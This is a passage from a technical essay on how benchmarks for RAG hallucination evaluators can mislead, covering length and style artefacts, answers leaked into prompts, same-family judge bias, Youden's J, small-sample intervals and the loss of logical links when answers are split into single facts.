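| HaluEval | ChatGPT, on request | 100% |

On Natural Questions, scores averaged 0.493 for the swapped answers and 0.110 for the correct ones, with no overlap. On HaluEval, they averaged 0.332 for the wrong answers and 0.302 for the correct ones. A threshold that caught 95% of HaluEval's wrong answers therefore also flagged every correct one.

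ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's wrong answers on instruction (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), although the paper discussed here calls them real, in contrast to the synthetic ones made by swapping answers. ChatGPT received a question, the correct answer and some background text, and had to write a plausible wrong answer. The instructions listed four kinds of error: misunderstanding the question, contradicting the text, answering at the wrong level of detail or drawing a false inference. ChatGPT wrote two candidates and chose the one that looked more like a correct answer.

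The difference between 0% and 100% is therefore partly due to crude versus careful construction. RAGTruth is better evidence that this detector fails on realistic mistakes, because its errors occurred naturally. The 88% on RAGTruth comes from only 65 correct answers, but the lower end of its confidence interval is still 77%.

*The Semantic Illusion* also tested GPT-4o mini as a judge on HaluEval. Its false-alarm rate was only 7%, but it caught just 67% of the errors, against about 95% for the other detectors. A detector that flags fewer answers will usually raise fewer false alarms, so its false-alarm rate can't be compared directly with theirs. The paper estimates that embedding-based detectors would still have a false-alarm rate of about 78% if they caught only 67% of the errors, so the judge was clearly better.

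### Length

HaluEval's wrong answers stay on topic, but their length may reveal that they are wrong. The instructions let ChatGPT use about five more words than the correct answer had. Many correct answers are only a word or two long, such as "Conservative" for a question about a politician's party, so five extra words can make a wrong answer several times as long as the correct one.

Length is an even stronger clue in a financial data set that *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) analyses. The data set has 15,443 pairs, each with a correct and a wrong answer to the same question and source text. The wrong answers average 76.5 words and the correct ones 35. The shortest wrong answer has 28 words, while the median correct answer has 25. A rule that flags every answer of 28 words or more would therefore catch all the wrong answers and wrongly flag at most half of the correct ones.

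Length can also be a clue to wrong answers that nobody wrote on purpose. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answer about 11,600 questions without a reference, and GPT-4o mini judged the answers. They compared detectors that look for signs of uncertainty in the answering model with simple measures of length. Their main metric was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

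For Mistral, the average length of ten answers to the same question had an AUROC of 0.713. Of the five detectors, only semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers vary in meaning, scored higher, at 0.732. For Llama, the best measure of length had an AUROC of 0.751, and the best detector had 0.784.

The length clue comes from the models themselves, which made more mistakes in longer answers, and not from how the test was built. Mistral's accuracy was 69.7% when the prompt asked for concise answers and 60.4% when it asked for long ones. With the concise prompt, wrong answers were on average more than twice as long as correct ones, but with the prompt for long answers, both kinds had almost exactly the same average length. Test designers could therefore remove the clue by asking for long answers.

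The labels can also depend on an answer's length. Many earlier studies counted an answer as wrong if its ROUGE score against a known correct answer was below 0.3. Janiak and colleagues found that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below this threshold, whether or not they were right. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times raised the AUROC on one set of questions from 0.852 to 0.964, although it added no information.

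The detectors in *The Illusion of Progress* weren't given a reference, so their scores don't show how well RAG evaluators work. The paper's analysis of HaluEval is more relevant because that data set includes background text. HaluEval's wrong answers also tend to be longer than its correct ones.

### Style and wording

Even answers of equal length may differ in their choice of words or names. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tested for such clues by hiding the background text. The researchers trained DeBERTa, a fairly small language model, on HaluEval. On question answering, its F1 was 0.97 with the text and 0.96 without it. On summaries, hiding the text lowered F1 by 24%, so the model needed it much more.

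The paper attributes the result to implausible names or numbers in many of the wrong answers, which the model can notice from the question and answer alone. Extra length or knowledge of the facts from earlier training would explain the result equally well. Such knowledge would not be an artefact of how the wrong answers were made, but a model relying on it would not be checking the reference.

Chen and colleagues found another sign that HaluEval's wrong answers share a learnable pattern. They compared a Claude Sonnet 3.5 judge, which had no special training, with a much smaller Mistral model that they trained separately on each data set.

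| Data set | Errors | F1 of the Claude judge | F1 of the trained Mistral model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Written on request | 0.825 | 0.996 |
| RAGTruth, question answering | Natural | 0.617 | 0.671 |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 0.694 | 0.663 |

Training gave the small model a large advantage only on HaluEval. In a plot of embeddings, HaluEval's wrong answers are also separate from the correct ones, while the wrong answers in the other two sets overlap with the correct ones.

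This is consistent with the failure of embeddings in *The Semantic Illusion*, because that detector mainly measured how close an answer was to its source. A wrong answer can be as close to the source as a correct one and still have a recognisable style, so HaluEval is very hard for a detector that measures similarity but very easy for one trained on the style of its wrong answers. Neither result shows how well a detector checks facts.

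### Correct answers leaked into the prompt

Some experiments accidentally give the detector the correct answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested 22 detectors on six data sets. All 22 ran on Llama 3.3 70B, and a few also ran on 11 other open models. Most of the detectors look for signs of error in a model's internal activity. For four of the data sets, including HaluEval and MedHallu, the prompt contained both the correct and the wrong answer, so a detector could respond to differences in their wording.

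To measure this, the researchers built a control that compares only the words in the two answers. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal data set, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their own detector, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on HaluEval in this set-up but only 0.62 when the model answered freely.

The leak probably doesn't account for that whole drop. When the model answered freely, its own mistakes also replaced the errors ChatGPT had written on request, and natural mistakes may be harder to detect. The control scored 0.98 with the correct answer available for comparison, so its score shows that the two answers differ in wording, not that a wrong answer can be recognized when it appears alone.

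Not every experiment that uses HaluEval creates this leak, because the leak depends on how the experiment presents the data. In their own tests, Li and colleagues showed the model either the correct or the wrong answer, chosen at random.

RAGTruth is the part of *PARALLAX* closest to RAG evaluation, because its answers come from models that had source texts. Most of the detectors performed at about chance level on RAGTruth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that all 22 scored between 0.43 and 0.57, although their table also contains scores of 0.39 and 0.78. This result concerns detectors that read a model's internal activity, not evaluators that compare an answer with its reference. Chen and colleagues tested a Claude judge, which caught 86% of the wrong answers in RAGTruth's question-answering part and gave the right verdict on 81% of all answers.

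DRIFT did much better on HaluBench, the other data set without leaked answers, with an AUROC of 0.91. But the paper is inconsistent about whether wording reveals the labels there, since a table lists the control at 0.77 and a figure shows it at about 0.50. For evaluators that receive a reference, the useful lesson from *PARALLAX* is to show them one answer at a time, with no known correct answer in the prompt.

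### One model family as writer and judge

GPT-4 generated all of Face4RAG's synthetic wrong answers, and L-Face4RAG, the evaluator that Xu and colleagues developed, also runs on GPT-4. They describe the benchmark as independent of any underlying model. That is fair for the mix of error types, which they chose themselves, but the synthetic errors are limited to those GPT-4 could produce.

This could help or hurt an evaluator that runs on GPT-4. It might detect GPT-4's phrasing and flag the errors more readily, or it might rate the same false statements as plausible and miss them. Either effect could change how GPT-4 evaluators compare with those from other model families, but the paper tested only evaluators that run on OpenAI models. Neither effect is likely to explain L-Face4RAG's lead over FActScore and RAGAS, because the team ran those on GPT-4 too.

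Results on the real answers in Face4RAG weakly suggest that L-Face4RAG is too lenient towards the style of OpenAI's models. It was 81.5% accurate on GPT-3.5's answers and 86% on GPT-4's, compared with 87.5% to 93.5% on answers from the four models made by other companies. The gap could also arise if the errors in the OpenAI models' answers were subtler. Accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations because it combines missed errors with false alarms.

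Stronger evidence of bias comes from other tasks. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, for which models have little training data. All three models then translated every text into English. The researchers defined a model's bias as

$$\mathrm{bias}_i=\theta_{i,i}-\frac{1}{|M|-1}\sum_{o\neq i}\theta_{i,o}$$

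Here *M* is the set of models, and *θ<sub>i,o</sub>* is the average rank of model *i*'s translations in the test that model *o* made, where 1 is the best rank. The bias is negative if a model ranks better in its own test than in the other models' tests.

| What the model did in its own test | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Wrote the texts and graded the translations | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

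Writing the texts gave each model some advantage, even when an independent program graded the translations. The advantage grew when the model also graded them, and each model then came first in its own test. One likely reason is that a model's texts share habits of wording that the same model translates more easily. *Silencer* (2025) also found that models generally do better on tests they generate themselves, with an average bias of 0.103 in mathematical reasoning and 0.058 in language understanding.

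Both studies measured how well a model performs a task. Finding errors is different, because a model may be bad at noticing mistakes it considers plausible. HaluEval is a closer comparison, since ChatGPT wrote and selected the errors and was then tested on them. Li and colleagues found no consistent advantage for ChatGPT. It judged 62.6% of the question-answering items correctly, fewer than Claude 2 (69.8%), but outperformed all the other models on dialogues and summaries. The selection step may have lowered its scores, because ChatGPT kept the errors it found more plausible.

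The largest effect appears when a model supplies the labels. Chen and colleagues scored evaluators on TRIVIA+ once with labels from a language model and once with human labels. A Claude judge with a few worked examples in its prompt had an F1 of 0.929 against the model's labels but 0.692 against the human ones. The gap was much smaller for the trained Mistral model (0.708 and 0.663), which presumably shared fewer of the labelling model's mistakes. Face4RAG avoids most of this problem because people checked its labels, but GPT-4 still influenced the wording.

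### Testing for clues before using a test set

A few inexpensive tests can reveal most of these clues.

- **Hide the reference.** Train a classifier on the answers alone, and test it on answers to questions that it has not seen. If it does clearly better than chance, the answers contain clues. Adding the question to the input shows whether knowledge of the subject also helps.
- **Use length alone.** Calculate the AUROC of answer length, separately for each type of error. Xu and colleagues report an average of 289 characters for all synthetic answers but don't separate correct from wrong ones. Anyone can do so, because the data are public.
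- **Supply the wrong reference.** Give the evaluator under test a reference from another question. It should now flag nearly every answer, since the new reference supports none of them. If it still passes many of the originally correct answers and flags the originally wrong ones, it is not relying on the reference.
- **Match the edits.** Compare how many words the edits changed in correct and wrong answers, and where. The same model should make both kinds of edit, with similar instructions about length and style.

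An evaluator that scores no better overall than these simple baselines may still be checking facts, because two methods can reach the same score in different ways. To find out, the designer can remove the wrong answers that the baseline catches and measure the evaluator's recall on the rest. The remaining answers will be harder and less typical, so the designer should report both recall figures.

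Bias from a shared model family requires errors from at least two families. Let *R*(*A*, *B*) be the recall of an evaluator that runs on family *A* on errors that family *B* wrote. The effect of the pairing is then

$$\big[R(A,A)-R(A,B)\big]-\big[R(B,A)-R(B,B)\big]$$

Suppose evaluator *A* catches 80% of *A*'s errors and 70% of *B*'s, while evaluator *B* catches 75% of *A*'s and 70% of *B*'s. Evaluator *A* does 10 points better on its own family's errors, but *B* also does 5 points better on *A*'s errors, so *A*'s errors seem to be easier to catch. Only the remaining 5 points suggest a bias from the pairing. The designer should calculate the same difference for false alarms, because an evaluator biased toward its own family's style would flag fewer of that family's correct answers as well as fewer of its errors.

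If the verdicts are independent, this comparison requires about 1,200 errors from each family to distinguish a 5-point effect from chance. Face4RAG's synthetic part has about 905 errors, all from GPT-4.

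## Reading an evaluator's score on each error type

Xu and colleagues ran five evaluators on Face4RAG's 1,299 synthetic answers: FActScore, FELM, RAGAS, RefChecker and their own L-Face4RAG, which also checks the logical links between statements. They translated the prompts of the four older methods into Chinese. The table gives each evaluator's percentage recall on each error type. The FActScore and RAGAS results are from runs with GPT-4. The last row gives the false-alarm rate, which is 100 minus the accuracy the paper reports for positive samples.

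| Type of answer | Number | FActScore | FELM | RAGAS | RefChecker | L-Face4RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 199 | 94.0 | 42.2 | 94.0 | 95.5 | 97.0 |
| Contradiction | 137 | 100 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Entity inversion | 162 | 96.3 | 92.0 | 79.0 | 87.7 | 98.8 |
| Conflation | 63 | 68.3 | 22.2 | 52.4 | 63.5 | 76.2 |
| Conceptual substitution | 70 | 97.1 | 88.6 | 90.0 | 92.9 | 98.6 |
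| Overgeneralization | 112 | 87.5 | 69.6 | 58.9 | 55.4 | 90.2 |
| Causal confusion | 28 | 60.7 | 42.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 92.9 |
| Confusion of conditions | 50 | 72.0 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 | 80.0 |
| False inclusion | 41 | 51.2 | 4.9 | 53.7 | 36.6 | 51.2 |
| Other logical fallacy | 43 | 88.4 | 32.6 | 72.1 | 67.4 | 90.7 |
| *Correct answers wrongly flagged* | 394 | 66.5 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 23.9 | 3.8 |

In these 2024 results, L-Face4RAG has the highest or joint highest recall on every error type except false inclusion. Among the older methods, FActScore looks best at logical errors, with the highest recall in four of the five logical rows.

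FActScore flagged 262 of the 394 correct answers (66.5%), a higher rate than its 60.7% recall on causal confusion. Flagging two-thirds of the answers at random would catch about as many causal errors.

Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem either. An evaluator that flagged every answer would be right 69.7% of the time, because that share of the answers is wrong. That is higher than FELM (68.1%) and RAGAS on GPT-3.5 (69.6%), and only about two points below FActScore on GPT-4 (71.8%).

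### Subtracting the false alarms

A simple correction is to subtract the false-alarm rate from the recall. If *R<sub>t</sub>* is the recall on type *t* and *F* is the false-alarm rate, the difference is

$$J_t=R_t-F$$

This measure is known as Youden's *J*. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *Balanced Accuracy* for choosing between language-model judges. *J* is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that flags at random, however often it flags. A negative value means the evaluator flags a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones. Balanced accuracy equals (*J* + 1)/2, so it gives the same information on a different scale.

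The next table gives *J* in percentage points for some of the types.

| Type of error | FActScore | FELM | RAGAS | RefChecker | L-Face4RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong answers | 22 | 42 | 52 | 56 | 88 |
| Hallucination | 27 | 20 | 68 | 72 | 93 |
| Conflation | 2 | 0 | 26 | 40 | 72 |
| Overgeneralization | 21 | 47 | 33 | 31 | 86 |
| Causal confusion | −6 | 21 | 24 | 26 | 89 |
| Confusion of conditions | 6 | 32 | 24 | 28 | 76 |
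| False inclusion | −15 | −17 | 27 | 13 | 47 |

FActScore falls from first to last among the older methods on overgeneralization, causal confusion and conditions. On false inclusion, it caught 21 of 41 errors, the same number as L-Face4RAG, but its *J* is 62 points lower because it flagged many more correct answers.

The correction also changes how much a stronger model appears to help. When Xu and colleagues moved FActScore from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, its recall across all error types rose from 84.8% to 88.5%. Its false-alarm rate rose by about the same amount, from 62.7% to 66.5%, so *J* stayed at 22. FActScore flagged more answers with GPT-4 but was no better at telling wrong answers from correct ones. The same change raised RAGAS's *J* from 40 to 52, because its recall rose while its false-alarm rate fell.

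Collot and colleagues show why *J* matters to someone who uses an evaluator to compare two systems. If a share *x* of a system's answers is wrong, the evaluator will flag a share

$$y=Rx+F(1-x)$$

so a true difference of Δ*x* between two systems appears as *J* · Δ*x*. Suppose that one RAG system is wrong in 30% of its answers and another in 40%. With its overall rates from Face4RAG, FActScore would flag 73.1% and 75.3%, which shrinks a gap of ten points to about two. L-Face4RAG would flag 30.3% and 39.1%. If a system began to make causal errors in answers that had been correct, FActScore's negative *J* on that type implies that its measured error rate would fall slightly.

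This calculation assumes that the evaluator has the same recall and false-alarm rate on both systems. If it wrongly flags 5% of one system's correct answers and 10% of the other's, it will report a difference even when both make the same number of errors. Arawjo (2026, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*) therefore warns against running statistical tests directly on a judge's scores. Arawjo proposes labeling a smaller sample by hand, estimating the judge's bias from it and correcting the comparison.

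*J* gives recall and the false-alarm rate equal weight, although someone who has to read every flag may care much more about false alarms. The detector described earlier that found every real error in a set of scientific reviews has an excellent *J* of 78 points, yet it raised more than twelve false flags for each real error. A high false-alarm rate also caps *J* on every error type. FActScore caught all 137 contradictions, but its *J* there is only 33.5 because of its false alarms. It is therefore best to report recall and the false-alarm rate beside *J*.

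The negative values are also hard to interpret because the false-alarm rate averages all the correct answers, including GPT-4's paraphrases and summaries. A false inclusion may differ from the original answer by only a "such as". If FELM rarely flags original answers but often flags summaries, it could flag few false inclusions and still have a false-alarm rate of 22%. Correct answers with similar edits would make a fairer comparison.

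### How many answers are behind each figure

The counts in the first table are calculated from the paper's percentages. For causal confusion, the seven published recall figures (two each for FActScore and RAGAS, and one for each of the others) are 64.29, 60.71, 42.86, 39.29, 50, 50 and 92.86%, which correspond to 18, 17, 12, 11, 14, 14 and 26 answers out of 28. The same method gives 394 positive samples, which add up to exactly 1,299 with the 905 negative ones.

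The counts also reproduce the published overall accuracy of every evaluator except RAGAS on GPT-4. Its figures by type add up to 995 correct verdicts, while its overall accuracy of 76.37% implies 992, so one of its published figures must be slightly wrong, though not by enough to matter here.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that even a large benchmark can contain groups too small for the usual error bars. Those error bars extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. They rely on the central limit theorem (the CLT of the title), so they work well only for large samples. L-Face4RAG caught 26 of 28 causal errors, and the error bars for that score would run from 83% to an impossible 102%. For a method that caught all 137 contradictions, they would have no width, as if its recall were certain to be 100%.

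Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 small test sets with known true accuracies. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for an observed share *p* of *n* answers is

$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. It stays between 0 and 100%, and it keeps some width even when an evaluator catches everything.

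| Result | Answers caught | Recall | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-Face4RAG, causal confusion | 26 of 28 | 92.9% | 77% to 98% |
| FActScore, causal confusion | 17 of 28 | 60.7% | 42% to 76% |
| RAGAS or RefChecker, causal confusion | 14 of 28 | 50.0% | 33% to 67% |
| RAGAS, false inclusion | 22 of 41 | 53.7% | 39% to 68% |
| L-Face4RAG, false inclusion | 21 of 41 | 51.2% | 36% to 66% |
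| FELM, false inclusion | 2 of 41 | 4.9% | 1% to 16% |
| L-Face4RAG, hallucination | 193 of 199 | 97.0% | 94% to 99% |

FActScore's interval for causal confusion includes 66.5%, its false-alarm rate on correct answers. The data therefore don't show that it flags causal errors less often than correct answers, but they also provide no evidence that it detects causal errors. The four older methods each caught between 12 and 17 of the 28 causal errors, and these results are too close to rank the methods on so small a sample.

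L-Face4RAG's lead over RefChecker on causal confusion, by contrast, is very unlikely to be due to chance. All the evaluators judged the same 28 answers, so comparing them answer by answer is more sensitive than comparing their separate intervals. L-Face4RAG missed only two answers, so RefChecker caught at most two that L-Face4RAG missed, and L-Face4RAG caught between 12 and 14 that RefChecker missed. Even for the least favourable split, 14 to 2, a result at least that uneven would occur only about 0.4% of the time if the two were equally good. On false inclusion, RAGAS is ahead of L-Face4RAG by a single answer, which is no evidence of a difference.

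Estimating recall to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 answers of a given error type, and estimating it to within 5 points takes nearly 400. Arawjo's software gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items. The first table has 50 recall figures, so even if every 95% interval were perfectly calibrated, two or three would be expected to miss the true value. The most striking figure in a table is more likely than the others to be partly due to chance.

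The intervals also assume that the answers are independent. Xu and colleagues rewrote each source answer for every type of error, so the same question can appear under several types. This makes the types easier to compare, because differences between topics partly cancel. But the 905 wrong answers carry less information about overall recall than 905 unrelated ones would, because a confusing reference may lead an evaluator to misjudge every version of its answer. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals that ignore such clusters are unreliable, and that the standard adjustment for clusters doesn't fully fix them on small sets.

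### Scoring by pairs

Instead of counting flags, a researcher can give the evaluator each wrong answer and the correct answer it came from, and check whether it ranks the correct one higher. If *S* is the evaluator's score, *a<sub>i</sub>* the correct version of answer *i* and *ã<sub>i</sub>* the wrong one, then accuracy over *n* pairs is the share for which

$$S(a_i)>S(\tilde a_i)$$

The two versions are nearly identical, as in BUMP's human-written pairs, so length or topic can't explain a difference in their scores. The method needs no threshold for turning scores into flags. Collot and colleagues note that an uneven mix doesn't distort plain accuracy, since every pair contains one correct and one wrong answer.

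Pairs also give *J* a concrete meaning. Suppose that an evaluator only flags or passes each answer. Some pairs will have a flag on the wrong version alone, which is a success, and some will have a flag on the correct version alone, which is a reversal. Pairs with two flags or none are ties. Ties raise recall and the false-alarm rate equally, or leave both alone, so over matched pairs

$$R-F=\text{share of successes}-\text{share of reversals}$$

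For example, if an evaluator flags both versions in 50 pairs out of 100, only the wrong version in 20, only the correct version in 5 and neither in 25, its recall is 70% and its false-alarm rate is 55%. Most of its recall comes from the 50 pairs in which it flags both versions, and it flags wrong answers only 15 percentage points more often than correct ones.

Counting ties differently can greatly change an evaluator's accuracy. If ties count as failures, this evaluator's accuracy is 20%. If each tie counts as half a success, as it would on average if ties were broken by coin toss, its accuracy is 57.5%. When ties count as failures, an evaluator can therefore score below 50% without preferring wrong answers, because it gave many pairs equal scores.

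Good ranking doesn't guarantee good flagging either, as BUMP showed, and a user normally has no correct version to compare an answer with.

### FBI, a test of judges from 2024

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) used such comparisons to test general-purpose judges. Its benchmark, FBI, has 2,400 edited answers. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the original answers and inserted 1,884 errors of 22 types, including false facts, faulty calculations and spelling mistakes. The other 516 edits, mostly paraphrases, shouldn't affect the score. Seventeen graduate students checked the inserted errors by hand.

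The team tried three ways of judging. In the first, the judge scored each answer alone, and it caught an error if it gave the wrong version a lower score. In the second, it compared the two answers directly, and it caught an error if it chose the original whichever answer came first. In the third, it scored the wrong answer with the original supplied as a reference, and any score below 10 out of 10 counted as a catch. The table gives the percentage of errors that GPT-4 Turbo caught using one typical prompt for each method.

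| Error | Each answer scored alone | Two answers compared | Model answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact turned into its opposite | 54 | 73 | 100 |
| Name replaced | 49 | 72 | 91 |
| Number changed | 41 | 60 | 92 |
| Essential fact removed | 36 | 13 | 48 |
| Wrong calculation | 77 | 73 | 96 |
| Events or steps out of order | 25 | 3 | 34 |

The judge had to rely on its own knowledge in the first two columns, so the task differs from checking a RAG answer against its reference. The third column is closer to that task, and GPT-4 Turbo caught nearly all the changed facts in it. It still missed most answers with events out of order, an error that changes how statements relate but may leave each one true.

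The third column makes the evaluators look better than they are, because they also mark down harmless edits. GPT-4 Turbo gave less than full marks to 37% of these edits. Llama 3 70B marked down 99% of the factual errors, more than GPT-4 Turbo did, but also 87% of the harmless edits. Subtracting each model's rate on harmless edits from its rate on factual errors leaves 12 points for Llama and 52 for GPT-4 Turbo.

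The same subtraction casts doubt on one of the paper's conclusions. Doddapaneni and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo scored single answers better with a simple prompt than with a detailed grading guide. It caught 46% of factual errors with the simple prompt and 27% with the guide. But it also changed its score on 29% of the harmless edits with the simple prompt, compared with 4% with the guide. If all those changes count as false alarms, subtracting them gives the guide the higher result, 23 points to 17. This comparison is approximate because the harmless edits cover all kinds of answers, not only factual ones.

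### REFLECT, a test of newer judges

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested 14 judges on a harder task, evaluating the work of AI agents that search the web, reason in many steps and write long reports with citations. Each of the 472 pairs in their benchmark, REFLECT, consists of an agent's work and a copy in which a language model inserted one error at a chosen place. Two annotators confirmed that each copy contained the intended error, that the original didn't, and that the edit introduced no other major fault.

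The edits are small. One swaps two citation numbers. Another recommends each of two traffic models for the conditions that suit the other. The benchmark labels this second error incoherence, while Face4RAG would call it entity inversion. Each judge scored the original and edited versions separately on several qualities from 1 to 5, and succeeded only if the original's average score was strictly higher. The table shows the success rates of four of the judges, in percent.

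| Where the error is | Pairs | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning steps, all types | 140 | 26.4 | 37.1 | 19.3 | 24.1 |
| Tool use: wrong tool chosen | 11 | 63.6 | 90.9 | 81.8 | 54.5 |
| Tool use: claim not supported by the retrieved source | 54 | 46.3 | 37.0 | 51.9 | 22.2 |
| Report: invented, unsupported or wrongly cited content | 83 | 51.8 | 33.7 | 37.3 | 30.1 |
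| Report: missing or off-topic content | 58 | 39.7 | 39.7 | 29.3 | 41.4 |
| Report: contradictions and poor logical order | 29 | 55.2 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 31.0 |

The best overall score by any judge was 45.7% on reasoning errors, 54.5% on tool-use errors and 47.5% on report errors. GPT-5.4 scored much higher on wrongly chosen tools, at 90.9%, but this represents only 10 of 11 pairs. The Wilson interval for that score runs from 62% to 98%, and the group is below Arawjo's minimum of 15.

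Ties probably explain much of the low accuracy. Qwen3-32B succeeded on none of the 140 reasoning pairs, whereas a judge that ranked them at random without ties would succeed on about 70, so Qwen3-32B almost certainly gave most pairs equal scores. The judges were also rating the general quality of long pieces of work on a coarse scale, and a judge might detect a swapped citation and still give the report 4 out of 5. The results therefore don't show that these models would miss the same errors if asked whether each claim agreed with its source.

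The judges were much more accurate when they scored single steps or passages. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 37.1% to 55.7% on reasoning and from 38.0% to 55.3% on reports, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 32.5% to 56.9% on reports. Some of this gain may come from directing the judge to the passage that contains the error. In ordinary use nobody knows which passage that is, so the judge has to examine all of them and may raise a false alarm on each.

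### Whether the evaluator found the intended error

Recall on an error type counts every flag on an answer that contains an error of that type, whatever caused the flag. Suppose an answer about the nurses reads, "Night-shift nurses slept 5.5 hours. They slept less because they drank more coffee." An evaluator might flag it after misreading the number of hours in the reference. The flag counts as a success on causal confusion, although the evaluator missed the causal error.

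The false-alarm rate gives a rough idea of how often this happens. Suppose that an evaluator truly detects a share *d* of the errors, and flags the remaining answers as often as it flags correct ones. Then

$$R=d+(1-d)F,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=\frac{R-F}{1-F}$$

RAGAS on GPT-4 caught 14 of the 28 causal errors and had a false-alarm rate of 26.4%. This gives *d* = 32%, or about nine real detections and five lucky flags. The correction is tiny for L-Face4RAG because L-Face4RAG has so few false alarms. The formula doesn't cover lucky flags caused by additional errors that GPT-4 wrote into an answer. Such errors may be common, since the wrong answers in Face4RAG average more than three inconsistent segments.

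A direct test is to ask the evaluator where the error is. The designer records the place of each edit, and a flag counts only if the evaluator marks that place. REFLECT records the edited step or passage. For an error in an agent's steps, the judge must identify the exact step. For an error in a report, REFLECT scores the judge's location by its overlap with the edited passage. Face4RAG's annotators labelled every segment of an answer, so a researcher could compare an evaluator's marks with these labels. But if several segments are wrong, the researcher would also need to know which one contains the intended error.

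An evaluator can mark the right sentence for the wrong reason. For example, it could mark the sentence about coffee and say that the reference never mentions coffee, which is false. To get credit for detecting causal confusion, it should say that the reference doesn't present coffee as the cause of the shorter sleep. Checking this requires judging the explanations, which takes time if people do it and introduces new mistakes if a language model does.

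Doddapaneni and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to read GPT-4 Turbo's explanations in cases where the score hadn't fallen. They conclude that explanations help only a little, but the benefit depended heavily on the prompt. With a simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo lowered its score for 220 of the 483 factual errors, and its explanations mentioned a mistake in another 21 cases. With a prompt to look for invented content, it lowered its score for only 127, but its explanations mentioned a mistake in another 111. GPT-4 Turbo apparently detected about as many errors with either prompt (241 and 238 in total), and the main difference was how often it lowered the score for them.

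GPT-3.5 Turbo checked only whether an explanation mentioned any mistake, so some explanations may describe a mistake other than the inserted one. A stricter check would give the explanation grader the original and edited sentences and ask whether the explanation identifies the change. The designer should also give the evaluator the correct answers, because an evaluator that must always name a fault will name one in those too.

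## Why evaluators that split answers into single facts miss logical errors

FActScore, RAGAS and RefChecker split an answer into separate claims and check each one. This works well for a wrong date or name, which is still wrong on its own. But a logical error can lie entirely in the connection between two claims, and that connection may be lost when the evaluator separates them.

In the invented survey, night-shift nurses slept less than day-shift nurses and drank more coffee. A wrong answer links the two findings: "Night-shift nurses slept less because they drank more coffee." An evaluator might split this into two facts:

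- Night-shift nurses slept less.
- Night-shift nurses drank more coffee.

The reference supports both, so the answer passes. The only error was the word "because", which neither fact contains.

Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025), in *CLATTER*, state the assumption behind this kind of checking. They treat a sentence as a conjunction of smaller facts, so a source supports the sentence if it supports every fact. For a sentence *H* and facts *h*<sub>1</sub> to *h<sub>n</sub>*, this requires

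$$h_1\land h_2\land\dots\land h_n\equiv H$$

The coffee sentence makes three claims, about sleep, coffee and the cause, but the split left out the cause. If an answer passes whenever all its facts pass, losing a claim can only make the evaluator more lenient. A better split would add a third fact, "Drinking more coffee made the nurses sleep less." The RAGAS score would then fall from 1 to 2/3, which illustrates why Belikova and Rykov warn that scores from different ways of splitting are not interchangeable.

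Splitting an answer into facts can keep a cause that the answer states, but smaller facts make losing it more likely. Eliav and colleagues describe a trade-off in which many small claims increase the risk that something is missing or distorted, while a few large ones are harder to check.

### Conditions and scope

Conditions cause a further problem, because only some of them can be split without changing their meaning. Let *A* be having a doctor's referral, *B* having done a year of night work, and *C* being able to join the sleep programme. The reference says that *A* and *B* are necessary, and this splits cleanly:

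$$C\to(A\land B)\;\equiv\;(C\to A)\land(C\to B)$$

"A nurse needs a referral and a year of night work" means the same as "A nurse needs a referral" and "A nurse needs a year of night work" together. The wrong answer, "Any nurse with a doctor's referral and a year of night work can join", says that the two are sufficient, and this does not split:

$$(A\land B)\to C\;\not\equiv\;(A\to C)\land(B\to C)$$

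One possible split is "Nurses can join the programme", "Joining involves a referral" and "Joining involves a year of night work". The reference supports all three, but the split drops the claim that the two conditions together are enough. Another is "Any nurse with a referral can join" and "Any nurse with a year of night work can join". The evaluator would flag these, but the answer never made either claim. If the reference did say that the two conditions together were enough, this second split would make the evaluator flag a correct answer.

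Splitting an answer into single facts often leaves an overgeneralization intact, because the error is inside one fact. "Hospital staff on night shifts slept 5.5 hours" is a single fact, and it visibly covers more people than the nurses in the reference. But an answer can put the scope in a separate clause, as in "Night-shift nurses slept 5.5 hours, and this is true of all hospital staff." Splitting that sentence may produce one supported fact and the fragment "This is true of all hospital staff", which an evaluator can't check without knowing what "this" refers to.

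### How L-Face4RAG works

Xu and colleagues designed L-Face4RAG to keep such connections intact and then check them. GPT-4 carries out every step.

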